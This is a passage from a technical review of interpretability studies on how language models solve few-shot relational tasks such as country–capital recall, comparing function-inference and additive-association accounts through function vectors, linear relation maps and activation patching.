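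Removing a group of heads together can also hide the effects of individual heads. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small Pythia models prompts with a hidden rule, such as "A if the two digits add up to more than 7, otherwise B". Among the heads that responded to the demonstrated labels, some supported the right answer and others suppressed it. In one case, removing the supporting heads lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 0.25, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both changed almost nothing. So a small effect from removing induction heads doesn't prove that none of them matters.

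The heads' roles also changed with the task. One group suppressed right answers on one of the rule tasks and on capitals, but supported them on antonyms. Wang used a different method from Todd and colleagues to select the heads, and the models were barely above chance on some of the rules, so these may not be the heads that carry the "capital of" relation in larger models.

### From separate examples to one signal

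Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced how information moves from the demonstrations to the last position in Gemma-2 2B, an open model from 2024. They treated the prompt as a network of positions linked by attention. To cut a link from one position to another, they replaced the vectors that the second position receives from the first with vectors from a prompt whose inputs and outputs were all random words. They could then cut all but a few chosen links and see how well the model still performed.

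In the simplest network Bakalova and colleagues tried, each capital receives information only from its own country, and the last position receives information from all the capitals and the query, so the examples are processed separately until the end. On country–capital prompts with ten examples, this network reached 41 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the intact model. Adding links from each country to the next and from each capital to the next raised accuracy to 80 per cent. Most of the added links operate in the lower half of the layers, before the last position gathers the results. The researchers call these two stages contextualisation and aggregation.

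The same test on larger versions of the model suggests that the first stage matters less for capitals as models grow. The figures are percentages of correct answers after ten examples.

| Model | All links | Separate examples | With links between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 88 | 41 | 80 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 90 | 78 | 89 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 89 | 80 | 89 |

For capitalising words, though, the network with separate examples did badly at every size, with 55, 16 and 34 per cent.

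Bakalova and colleagues tested what each link carries by replacing its contents with material from other prompts. The links between countries seem to carry the fact that the inputs are countries, because accuracy fell only when the replacement came from inputs of another kind. The links between capitals likewise carry the kind of output. The early stage therefore helps establish what sort of list the prompt contains, and neither type of link needs to carry the identity of a particular country or city.

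The links from the capitals to the last position carry more information than the kind of output expected. When the researchers replaced that information with information from mismatched pairs, such as "France: London, Canada: Beijing", the model failed at the task and often named a wrong capital. This implies that the signal depends on which country goes with which capital, which is a problem for the simplest form of primed association because it predicts that mismatching the pairs would change little.

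Matching people to their sports was an exception: the model kept more than 90 per cent of its accuracy when the pairs were mismatched, probably because it's enough to know that the task links people to sports. This fits the earlier finding that random labels sometimes do little harm. It also suggests that a model may use the pairing for one relation but only the kinds of words involved for another.

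Replacing valid pairs with other valid pairs made almost no difference on any of the five tasks, so the signal's effect on the answer doesn't depend on the particular examples. The heads that collect the signal also didn't give extra weight to examples similar to the query. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the vectors that determine where those heads attend with vectors from other prompts for the same relation, accuracy on capitals stayed at 80 to 81 per cent. If the model answered by finding the most similar country in the prompt, accuracy should have fallen.

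### Examples that fit more than one relation

Building a signal from separate examples is difficult when most of them are ambiguous. "France: Paris", for instance, fits both "capital of" and "largest city of". Bakalova and colleagues studied a similar problem with English verbs. "Put" is its own past tense, so "put: put" could be an example of the past tense or of copying.

Seven of the ten examples in each prompt were ambiguous in this way. The intact model still gave the past tense 95 per cent of the time. With separate examples, accuracy was 56 per cent, compared with 93 per cent on ordinary past-tense prompts. Most errors were copies of the query. Restoring more of the links between examples brought accuracy back to about 90 per cent.

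The links could help in two ways. An ambiguous pair such as "put: put" might come to represent the past tense after the model has read "run: ran". Or "run: ran" might produce a stronger signal because the model has also read "put: put". To tell these apart, the researchers replaced what the last position receives from each kind of example.

| Examples whose signal they replaced | Source of the replacement | Accuracy |
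|---|---|---|
| None | | 90 |
| Ambiguous | Prompts with only ambiguous examples | 90 |
| Ambiguous | Prompts with only clear examples | 94 |
| Clear | Prompts with only ambiguous examples | 2 |
| Clear | Prompts with only clear examples | 46 |

Accuracy fell by almost half in the last row, where the replacements came from valid past-tense examples that the model had processed in unambiguous prompts. "Run: ran" therefore carries a different signal when it has to outweigh several misleading examples. The signal from one example depends on which relations the other examples allow, but not on their exact words.

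A later study from the same research group, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured how the examples combine. For each example in a prompt, the researchers restricted attention so that the last position could read only that example and the query, and recorded the resulting function vector $v_i$. They then approximated the vector from the full prompt by a weighted sum:

$$v\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i$$

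Each example's weight depends on its place in the list and is the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma-2 2B, the average cosine between the weighted sum and the actual vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means an identical direction. Adding the weighted sum to a prompt without examples also reproduced most of the actual vector's effect.

Summing the examples doesn't make the model an additive scorer, because the sum includes only the examples, not the query. Later layers could still use the summed vector differently for the queries Peru and Kenya.

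The study also explains part of how a model handles ambiguity. On ordinary prompts, function-vector heads attend mainly to the most recent examples, but on ambiguous prompts they give more attention to clear examples. In a past-tense task where three of the ten examples were clear, those three received 32 per cent of the attention to examples when the model processed each example in isolation, barely more than the 30 per cent they would get from an equal split. Their share rose to 61 per cent when the examples could influence one another.

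Links between examples could improve a function vector by changing where the heads attend or the content they read there. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* tested the two separately by combining attention from one run with content from another. Changes in attention improved the vectors more consistently than changes in content, which sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples with unrelated ones damaged the vector much more than replacing the query did. Capitalisation was the exception, because the query helped to show which examples were informative.

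### The same relation in different formats

All the prompts so far have been lists of pairs. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether the signal stays the same when the format changes. They used seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and cause and effect, but not capitals. Each relation appeared as question-and-answer pairs in English, as question-and-answer pairs in French or Spanish, and as English multiple-choice questions whose answers were bracketed letters. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all from 2024.

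Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (cosine close to zero) when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts in the same format had an average cosine of 0.90. The format therefore affected a vector's direction much more than the relation did.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads with a more stable signal. For each head, they compared outputs across all pairs of prompts to see whether the outputs were more alike when the prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. They summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads into what they call concept vectors. These vectors clustered mainly by relation, though they still carried some information about format.

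The two kinds of vector came mostly from different heads. The top 20 heads for each kind had one head in common in one Llama model and none in the other, and four and one in the two Qwen models. Concept vectors are stable across formats partly because Opiełka and colleagues chose their heads for that stability. A more independent test is whether vectors taken from different formats change the model's answers in the same way.

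In this test, the model saw three examples of one relation followed by two of English-to-French translation. It normally continued with a translation, and the researchers added a vector to steer it back to the first relation. Function vectors generally had a larger effect than concept vectors when they came from English question-and-answer pairs, the format of the test prompts. When function vectors came from another format, their effect often shrank or disappeared, especially for multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller effects but worked more consistently across formats.

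For the query "salty", for example, the larger Llama assigned a probability of 49 per cent to the start of the French translation and 2 per cent to "sweet". The table shows which continuations gained the most probability, in percentage points, when Opiełka and colleagues added an antonym vector.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs | "sweet" (56) | "sweet" (49) |
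| French pairs | "su" (31), "dou" (27) | "sweet" (54) |
| English multiple choice | An opening bracket (53) | "sweet" (35) |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from French pairs therefore still carried the relation, and also pushed the output towards French, as an instruction would. The multiple-choice vector pushed the output towards the form of a multiple-choice answer, and none of its five largest gains was an antonym.

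### How a vector can be both portable and tied to a format

These results and Todd and colleagues' 2023 finding that a vector from lists of pairs also works in ordinary sentences can both hold, because the experiments changed different things. Todd and colleagues changed the text that received the vector, while the desired output was still a city's name in English. Opiełka and colleagues changed the prompts from which they extracted the vectors, including the language or form of the answer. A signal for "give the opposite as an English word" would work in many English sentences and still differ from one for "give the letter of the opposite".

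The low cosines also don't rule out a shared signal for the relation. Suppose that a function vector is the sum of a format part $f$ and a relation part $r$, and that different formats and relations all lie at right angles to one another. If the format part makes up 90 per cent of the vector's squared length, two relations in the same format have a cosine of

$$\frac{|f|^2}{|f|^2+|r|^2}=0.9$$

The vectors for the same relation in two formats have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, even though $r$ is identical in both. This would look much like the published pattern. One could check it by subtracting each format's average vector and comparing what remains.

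Another result from Opiełka and colleagues also fits a shared part. When they inserted head outputs from one format into prompts in another, the function-vector heads again had the most effect, and none of the concept-vector heads stood out. *From Stories to Features* (2026) offers only a parallel, because its vectors represent pairs of opposed concepts rather than few-shot relations. It found that changing the prompt format moved the vectors for 1,036 such pairs largely in the same few directions. Ten directions accounted for 71 to 75 per cent of the movement, compared with less than 1 per cent if it had been random.

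Concept vectors are closer than function vectors to an abstract representation of a relation, but there is less evidence that models use them to answer. They had little effect on prompts without examples, where function vectors work well. They seem able to strengthen a relation that is already in the prompt but not to introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads might detect the relation and the function-vector heads apply it, or that the concept-vector heads might be a backup that models rarely use.

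A relation signal tied to one prompt format is enough for the function account if it works for every input in that format. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a model answers few-shot prompts using a single representation of each relation across all formats.

### Familiar relations and new ones

Abstraction may also depend on whether the model already knows the relation. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, propose that models represent familiar and new tasks differently. Most of their evidence comes from small transformers they trained from scratch on artificial sequences.

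In one experiment, each sequence came from one of three Markov chains, rules that set the probability of the next symbol according to the current one. The model had to work out which chain produced the sequence. The chain plays the part of the relation here, and the current symbol plays the part of the query. Yan and colleagues define a task vector as the average internal vector for one chain, late in a sequence, minus the average for all chains. They found that the internal vector $h_t$ at position $t$ was close to

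$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_k\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average, $\theta_k$ is the task vector for chain $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ represents the current symbol. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to 1 and roughly matched the probability that Bayes' rule gives each chain after the symbols seen so far. When Yan and colleagues changed the weights, the model's predictions moved towards the mixture of chains they had chosen.

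In this model, the signal abstracts away from the particular examples. By the end of a long sequence, the task and the current symbol accounted for at least 92 per cent of the variation in the internal vectors at every layer, so little trace of the other symbols remained. The effects of task and symbol were largely separate in the early layers. Their interaction rose from under 0.1 per cent of the explained variation in the first layer to 51 per cent in the last, as one would expect if the model first identifies the rule and then applies it to the symbol.

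For unfamiliar tasks, the models used a different set of directions, nearly at right angles to the task vectors. This happened only when training included many different tasks. Yan and colleagues removed each set of directions in turn and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost on Markov chains, rolls of biased dice and linear regression. A loss of more than 100 per cent means the model did worse than it would have without useful context.

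| Sequences | Task-vector directions removed: familiar, new | Other directions removed: familiar, new |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chains | 132, 13 | 2, 100 |
| Dice | 211, 12 | 4, 96 |
| Linear regression | 84, −1 | 3, 85 |

Removing the task-vector directions mainly damaged performance on familiar tasks, while removing the other directions mainly damaged performance on new ones. This is strong evidence that these small models use two separate mechanisms, but they had only three common tasks to recognise, and their sequences were much simpler than language.

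The evidence from pretrained language models is only observational. Yan and colleagues examined 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, such as antonyms and English-to-French translation. With more demonstrations, the models' internal vectors moved towards the vector for the demonstrated task. When an unnatural transformation altered the inputs or answers, the vectors stayed nearly at right angles to the familiar task vectors. Gemma-3-4B did not follow the general pattern.

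If this division exists in large models, "capital of" would belong to the familiar group and arbitrary labels to the new one, which would explain why models need many more examples for arbitrary labels. But the division is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' proposal that models solve altered tasks by chaining familiar ones, because a model that found a capital and then reversed its letters should still represent "capital of" somewhere. That representation might be too small a part of the internal vector for this method to detect, or it might appear at another layer or position. To find out, researchers would have to remove the familiar task's directions from a pretrained model and check whether it could still do the altered task.

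## How the answer is computed from the input word

To produce "Lima", the model has to combine a signal for "capital of" with the input word "Peru". If it infers a function, it should first represent the argument, Peru, and then transform that representation in a way that depends on the relation. If it completes a familiar association, it should only add the influence of the "capital of" signal to that of "Peru".

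### The country appears before its capital

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used the logit lens to follow models as they answered questions about capitals. Each prompt asked for one country's capital and gave the answer, such as Paris for France, then asked for another country's capital. When the second country was Poland, the top word at the last position in GPT2-Medium, a small 24-layer model from 2019, was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards.

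Merullo and colleagues call the first stage argument formation and the switch function application. They found the same order, on average, when models capitalised words or put verbs into the past tense. Most of the other models they tested, including BLOOM, also showed this order, and the pattern was clearer in larger models.

The order doesn't prove that the model turns one word into the other, since one component could copy "Poland" and a later one could promote "Warsaw" independently. So the researchers examined the switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw", which happened when the MLP in layer 19 added its output to the residual stream. They saved that output as a vector, then ran GPT2-Medium on a meaningless prompt that repeated "table mug free China" and stopped just before the next "China". The model would normally continue the pattern, but when they replaced the MLP outputs in the last six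 layers with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top word.

Across many countries, the capitals vector moved the correct capital from about tenth place to about third on average, and into first place 21.3 per cent of the time. For about 37 per cent of countries, it had no real effect. Sometimes the model named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The capitals of US states rose from about 17th place to fourth. A vector for capitalising words put the right answer first in 53.5 per cent of trials, and one for the past tense did so in 7.8 per cent.

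Merullo and colleagues found no sign of this mechanism in three tasks where several inputs can share an output: naming an animal's category, a person's nationality and a country's official language. GPT2-Medium still got 73.2 per cent of the nationalities and 71.2 per cent of the languages right after one demonstration, so it must have another way to recall such facts. The mechanism appeared only some of the time when the task was to form noun plurals. In GPT-J, the saved vector worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for naming capital cities and forming the past tense.

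The failure on shared outputs makes sense if the mechanism adds a fixed vector $v$. If adding $v$ to the vectors for Balzac and another French writer gave exactly the vector for "French" both times, the two writers would need to have the same vector. Capitals don't have this problem, because each country has a different capital.

Merullo and colleagues describe the saved vector as applying a function, but an additive scorer might behave in the same way. The vector is identical for China and Poland, and it replaces the output of every remaining MLP. After that, only the later attention heads and the rescaling of the residual stream can make its effect depend on the country. If they contribute little, the score of a word $y$ is roughly

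$$\text{score}(y)\approx u_y^\top x+u_y^\top o$$

where $x$ is the vector that represents the country, $o$ is the saved vector, and $u_y$ is the vector that the model uses to score $y$. The first term measures how strongly $y$ is tied to China, and the second could simply favour capitals.

The starting ranks fit this reading. Even when nothing in the prompt concerned capitals, the correct capital ranked about tenth in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a vector that promoted all capitals equally could have lifted it to third. One could test this by measuring how much the vector raises "Beijing" and "Warsaw" for each of the two countries.

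### Arithmetic on word meanings

The saved vector resembles the offset between word vectors in older systems. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) looked for such offsets in Llama-2-7B's internal vectors. They ran each word through the model after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and saved the vector at the word's last token. They then checked whether Athens − Greece + China came closest to Beijing.

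With the raw vectors, the arithmetic was right 47 per cent of the time. Feucht and colleagues suspected that other information in the vectors was interfering, since a word's vector also reflects its spelling and whether it has a capital letter. To isolate meaning, they used the weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of earlier words. Each head has one matrix, $V$, that selects what to read from a vector and another, $O$, that determines what to write. The researchers multiplied every word's vector by

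$$L=\sum_{h} O_hV_h$$

and repeated the arithmetic. Accuracy rose to 80 per cent. On capitals, the arithmetic did as well as Llama-2-7B itself did with five demonstrations. It needed only the 256 strongest of the matrix's 4,096 directions. For changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding", heads that copy exact tokens gave better results than heads that copy meanings.

This test is easier than the older ones because the only possible answers were words from the same task, but harder because they included the words in the question, which made up many of the wrong answers on verb forms. Since the arithmetic took place outside the model, the test does not show that the model uses a constant offset to answer, only that "capital of" is close to one in part of the model's vectors.

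Feucht and colleagues didn't expect the method to work for opposites, because adding the same offset can't turn a word into its opposite and also turn that opposite back into the word.

### A separate linear map for each relation

A matrix can do more than an offset. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the model's computation for a relation $r$ is close to

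$$o\approx W_r s+b_r$$

Here $s$ is the vector at the subject's last token in an earlier or middle layer, and $o$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. For capitals, the subject is the country. The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ are the same for every subject but differ between relations. An offset is the special case in which $W_r$ leaves $s$ unchanged.

This equation differs from an additive scorer in an important way. Under it, the score of a word $y$ is

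$$\text{score}(y)=u_y^\top W_r s+u_y^\top b_r$$

The first term multiplies a factor that depends on the relation by one that depends on the query, so changing the relation can change the query's effect. For example, if the vectors for the seven weekdays were equally spaced around a circle, a rotation by a seventh of a turn would take each day to the next, and the reverse rotation would take it to the previous one. Both rotations are linear maps, so linear maps could solve both tasks, which no additive scorer can do.

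Hernandez and colleagues didn't train a new predictor to find $W_r$, which could have learned the facts by itself. They measured how the model's own final vector changes when $s$ changes very slightly. They then averaged the result over eight examples of the relation:

$$W_r=\operatorname{mean}_i\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right]_{s_i},\qquad b_r=\operatorname{mean}_i\bigl[F(s_i)-W_i s_i\bigr]$$

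$F$ is the part of the model between $s$ and $o$, and $W_i$ is the matrix from example $i$ alone. The averages gave changes that were in the right direction but too small, so the researchers also multiplied $W_r$ by a constant.

They tested the map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same first token. Causality measures whether reversing the map shows how to change the model's answer. To make a model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet, the experimenter adds

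$$\Delta s=W_r^{-1}(o'-o)$$

to his vector, where $o'$ is the final vector for a guitarist, and then lets the rest of the model run. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction.

In their main tests, Hernandez and colleagues covered 47 relations in GPT-J and used only facts that the model recalled correctly. Faithfulness was above 60 per cent for almost half the relations. A plain offset did worse than the map in all four categories of relation: facts, common sense, language and social bias. Causality was higher than faithfulness for nearly every relation, so the map was often good enough to redirect an answer even when it didn't reproduce the model's predictions well.

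Linear methods failed badly on some relations. For companies and their chief executives, none exceeded 6 per cent faithfulness, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The worst cases mostly had names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many such names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. A function doesn't have to be linear, so these failures mean only that this evidence for the function account is missing, not that the account is wrong.

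Most of the prompts stated the relation in words and gave demonstrations. In one experiment, Hernandez and colleagues removed the stated relation and left only pairs, as in "LeBron James basketball Roger Federer tennis Lionel Messi". A linear map still fitted GPT-J's computation. The map's faithfulness kept improving in later layers, whereas it fell sharply after layer 17 when the prompt stated the relation. So, at least for athletes and their sports, a linear map also describes how a model answers a few-shot prompt.

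The maps can also recover facts that the model fails to output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence again. GPT-J's top completion was correct in 2 per cent of the 11,891 cases. When they applied the relation's map to the vector at the last mention of the subject, the top word was correct in 54 per cent of cases. The vector for "England" can therefore contain the information needed to find "London" even when the rest of the prompt leads the model to a different answer.

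### Linear maps form when pairs are frequent

Whether a relation has a linear map seems to depend partly on how often its subjects and answers appear together in the training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 factual relations in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, whose training text is public. For OLMo, they counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its answer. They also tested eight versions of the model saved at points between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training.

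Across relations, the causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often, on average, subjects and their answers occurred together. It correlated less with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the answers alone (0.59). Merullo and colleagues treated a causality score above 0.9 as nearly perfect. Relations consistently reached that level once their pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Some relations reached it with fewer occurrences.

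The stage of training made little difference. If a relation's pairs had occurred together often enough early in training, the model usually had a good linear map for the relation by then. The thresholds suggest that larger models need fewer occurrences, but three models are too few to establish this.

These results change how to interpret the link between frequency and accuracy. That link supports the association account, but common pairs are also the ones for which a single map from subjects to answers is most likely to exist, so the model's computation looks most like a function for those same pairs.

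The counts are averages over whole relations, so they don't show what happens to a rare pair within a common relation. A map for "capital of" might form because texts often mention France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, and then work equally well for Burkina Faso, or it might work only for the countries that made up most of the count. The study is also correlational. Relations between countries and cities are frequent, but they also have fewer possible answers than relations whose answers are people's names, which could make them easier to fit with a linear map. Changing how often chosen pairs appear in the training text would separate the effect of frequency from the effect of having fewer possible answers.

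There is some evidence that the quality of the linear maps reflects word frequency in more detail than the model's accuracy does. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate how often an answer word occurs in the training text. When the predictor used the quality of the linear maps, about 70 per cent of its estimates were within a factor of ten for relations left out of its training. That share was about 30 percentage points lower when it used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities of correct answers. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana's name occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

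A model can also answer accurately without a linear map. OLMo-7B matched stars to the correct constellations 84 per cent of the time after five demonstrations, although the causality score for that relation was only 44 per cent and the pairs had occurred together about 21 times on average. Stars were an exception, since accuracy and causality in the final version of the model differed by an average of 11 points or less across relations.

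### Answers that win on two separate grounds

The linear map describes the computation as a whole. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined the individual components that contribute to this computation and found something closer to association. They studied Pythia-2.8B on prompts that state a relation in words, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They applied a form of the logit lens to each component's output to see which words it promotes, and split each attention head's contribution by the words it came from.

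| Component | Source of its information | Words it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Mainly the subject | Attributes of the subject, whatever the relation |
| Relation heads | Mainly the words that state the relation | Many members of the output set, whatever the subject |
| Mixed heads | Both | Members of the output set, especially the right answer |
| MLPs at the last position | Probably the relation | Many members of the output set |

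When a model is asked for the capital of Germany, some components raise the scores of words tied to the subject, such as "Berlin", "Rhine" and "BMW", and others raise the scores of words tied to the relation, such as "Berlin", "London" and "Rome". Only "Berlin" is raised by both, so it gets the highest score even if neither kind of component would have ranked it first alone.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the subject heads, one of which promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where a sport can't be the answer. Relation heads, by contrast, promoted some cities more than others, but this pattern hardly changed with the country. Patching the most important relation heads didn't reduce performance on average.

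If the model had only subject heads and relation heads of this kind, it would be an additive scorer. But Chughtai and colleagues use "additive" more loosely, to mean that several different components each support the right answer and that their sum is more reliable than any of them alone. Under this definition, a single component can still depend on both the subject and the relation.

Some components depend on both the subject and the relation. Earlier layers have already moved information about the subject to the words that state the relation before a mixed head attends to them, so even the part of the head's output that comes from those words can favour the right answer. How strongly subject heads attend to the subject sometimes depends on the relation. Preliminary results also suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. Under the definitions used for few-shot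 prompts, Pythia's recall is therefore a mixture, because much of it is additive but the relation and the subject also interact.

Even the subject heads have features of both function inference and word association. A head that extracts the right country from the vector of any landmark computes a function from landmarks to countries, but it does so whether or not the answer should be a country. The relation in the prompt therefore doesn't select the function. Relation heads make the selection afterwards by raising the scores of countries in general. Some subject heads are less general, and one that Chughtai and colleagues examined recognised basketball but no other sport.

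These prompts name the relation with the words "in the country of", so a few-shot prompt would need its demonstrations to convey that relation instead. Todd and colleagues' capitals vector promoted other cities in the right country almost as much as the capital, which suggests that something similar happens in few-shot prompts, although addition alone couldn't explain the vector's effect.

### Replacing the relation

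Researchers can test how the two parts combine by replacing one inside the model and leaving the other unchanged. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tried this with relations in Llama-3-8B. They used prompts with 12 demonstrations, drawn from 34 relations, and looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream that contained most of the information about the task. At layer 30 of 32, they found that 68 to 73 of the 4,096 directions were enough.

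Disrupting the demonstrations, for example by shuffling the answers, reduced accuracy from 66.0 to 40.0 per cent. Copying 73 directions from an intact prompt with the same query raised it to 60.5 per cent, while copying all the other directions had no effect. A second experiment used entities that have an answer under two relations. Transferring the selected directions from a prompt for one relation to a prompt for the other made the model switch to the answer for the first relation 58.8 per cent of the time, compared with at most 3.3 per cent for random directions or directions for an unrelated task.

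This result may not show that a model can exchange one relation for another, because the transferred vector could have contained the answer itself. Both prompts concerned the same entity, and the model had probably computed most of its answer by layer 30. Tang and colleagues also chose the directions by how strongly they varied with the target outputs. The comparison with random directions doesn't rule out this explanation, since random directions would contain little information about either the relation or the answer.

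Their results for other layers make the problem more serious. Copying the whole vector at the query had almost no effect in layers 0 to 14, and the effect grew steeply only after layer 21. Function vectors, by contrast, can trigger a relation from a model's early and middle layers. A fairer test would copy the directions from a prompt about a different entity, as Hendel and colleagues did with their task vectors, so that the answer couldn't be copied along with them.

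### Replacing a country that the prompt never mentions

Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, avoided that problem by replacing the input of a relation. Their few-shot prompts had a hidden step. For example, the answer to "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," is "Beijing", but the prompt never names the country that links each city to a capital. A model could go directly from Shanghai to Beijing or first identify China as the country Shanghai is in. Gemma-2-27B did well on such prompts with 20 demonstrations.

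To test whether the model represents the country, the researchers used one prompt that paired universities with their countries' telephone codes and another that paired cities with capitals. They copied the output of a few attention heads at the last position from the first prompt to the second. Suppose the first prompt ends with a Swiss university, whose answer is "41", and the second ends with Birmingham, whose answer is "London". If the copied output contains the first prompt's answer, the model should become more likely to answer "41". If it contains the country, the model should become more likely to answer "Bern", which is not the answer to either prompt.

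Replacing the output of a single pair of heads in layer 24 made the capital of the copied country the top answer more than 40 per cent of the time and put it among the top ten at least 73 per cent of the time. Without the replacement, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The outputs of these heads were also similar for prompts about the same country, even when one was about a landmark and the other about a city.

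This is good evidence that the model represents an argument and then uses it for whatever task the demonstrations show. The country's name was in neither prompt, so the heads can't have copied it. A direct association between Birmingham and London, or between a university and its telephone code, can't explain why "Bern" becomes more likely.

The number of demonstrations affected whether the model used this step. With 20 demonstrations, replacing the heads' output had the large effect described above. With two, it had little effect, and the new capital often still ranked around 1,000th, even though the heads' outputs already differed somewhat between countries. The demonstrations therefore seem to help the model use information about the country that it would have computed anyway. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller and much less accurate version, showed a weaker and noisier form of the same mechanism.

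Hong and colleagues also found heads, mostly in later layers, whose outputs depended on whether the answer should be a capital or a telephone code. These outputs stayed similar when the researchers shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, which removed the relation between inputs and answers but kept the kind of answer. The later heads may therefore promote capitals in general, much like the relation heads in Pythia. The MLPs at the last position mattered less than the attention heads and also responded mainly to the kind of answer. In GPT2-Medium, by contrast, an MLP converted the country to its capital.

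The final step from Switzerland to Bern could therefore still be additive. The heads in layer 24 might raise the scores of everything associated with Switzerland, including "Bern" and "41", while the later heads raise the scores of capitals. The capital's rank doesn't show whether this happens or the model applies a function that takes Switzerland as its argument. One could tell these apart by copying the same country into a prompt about capitals and a prompt about telephone codes, and checking whether "Bern" gains more relative to "41" in the capitals prompt.
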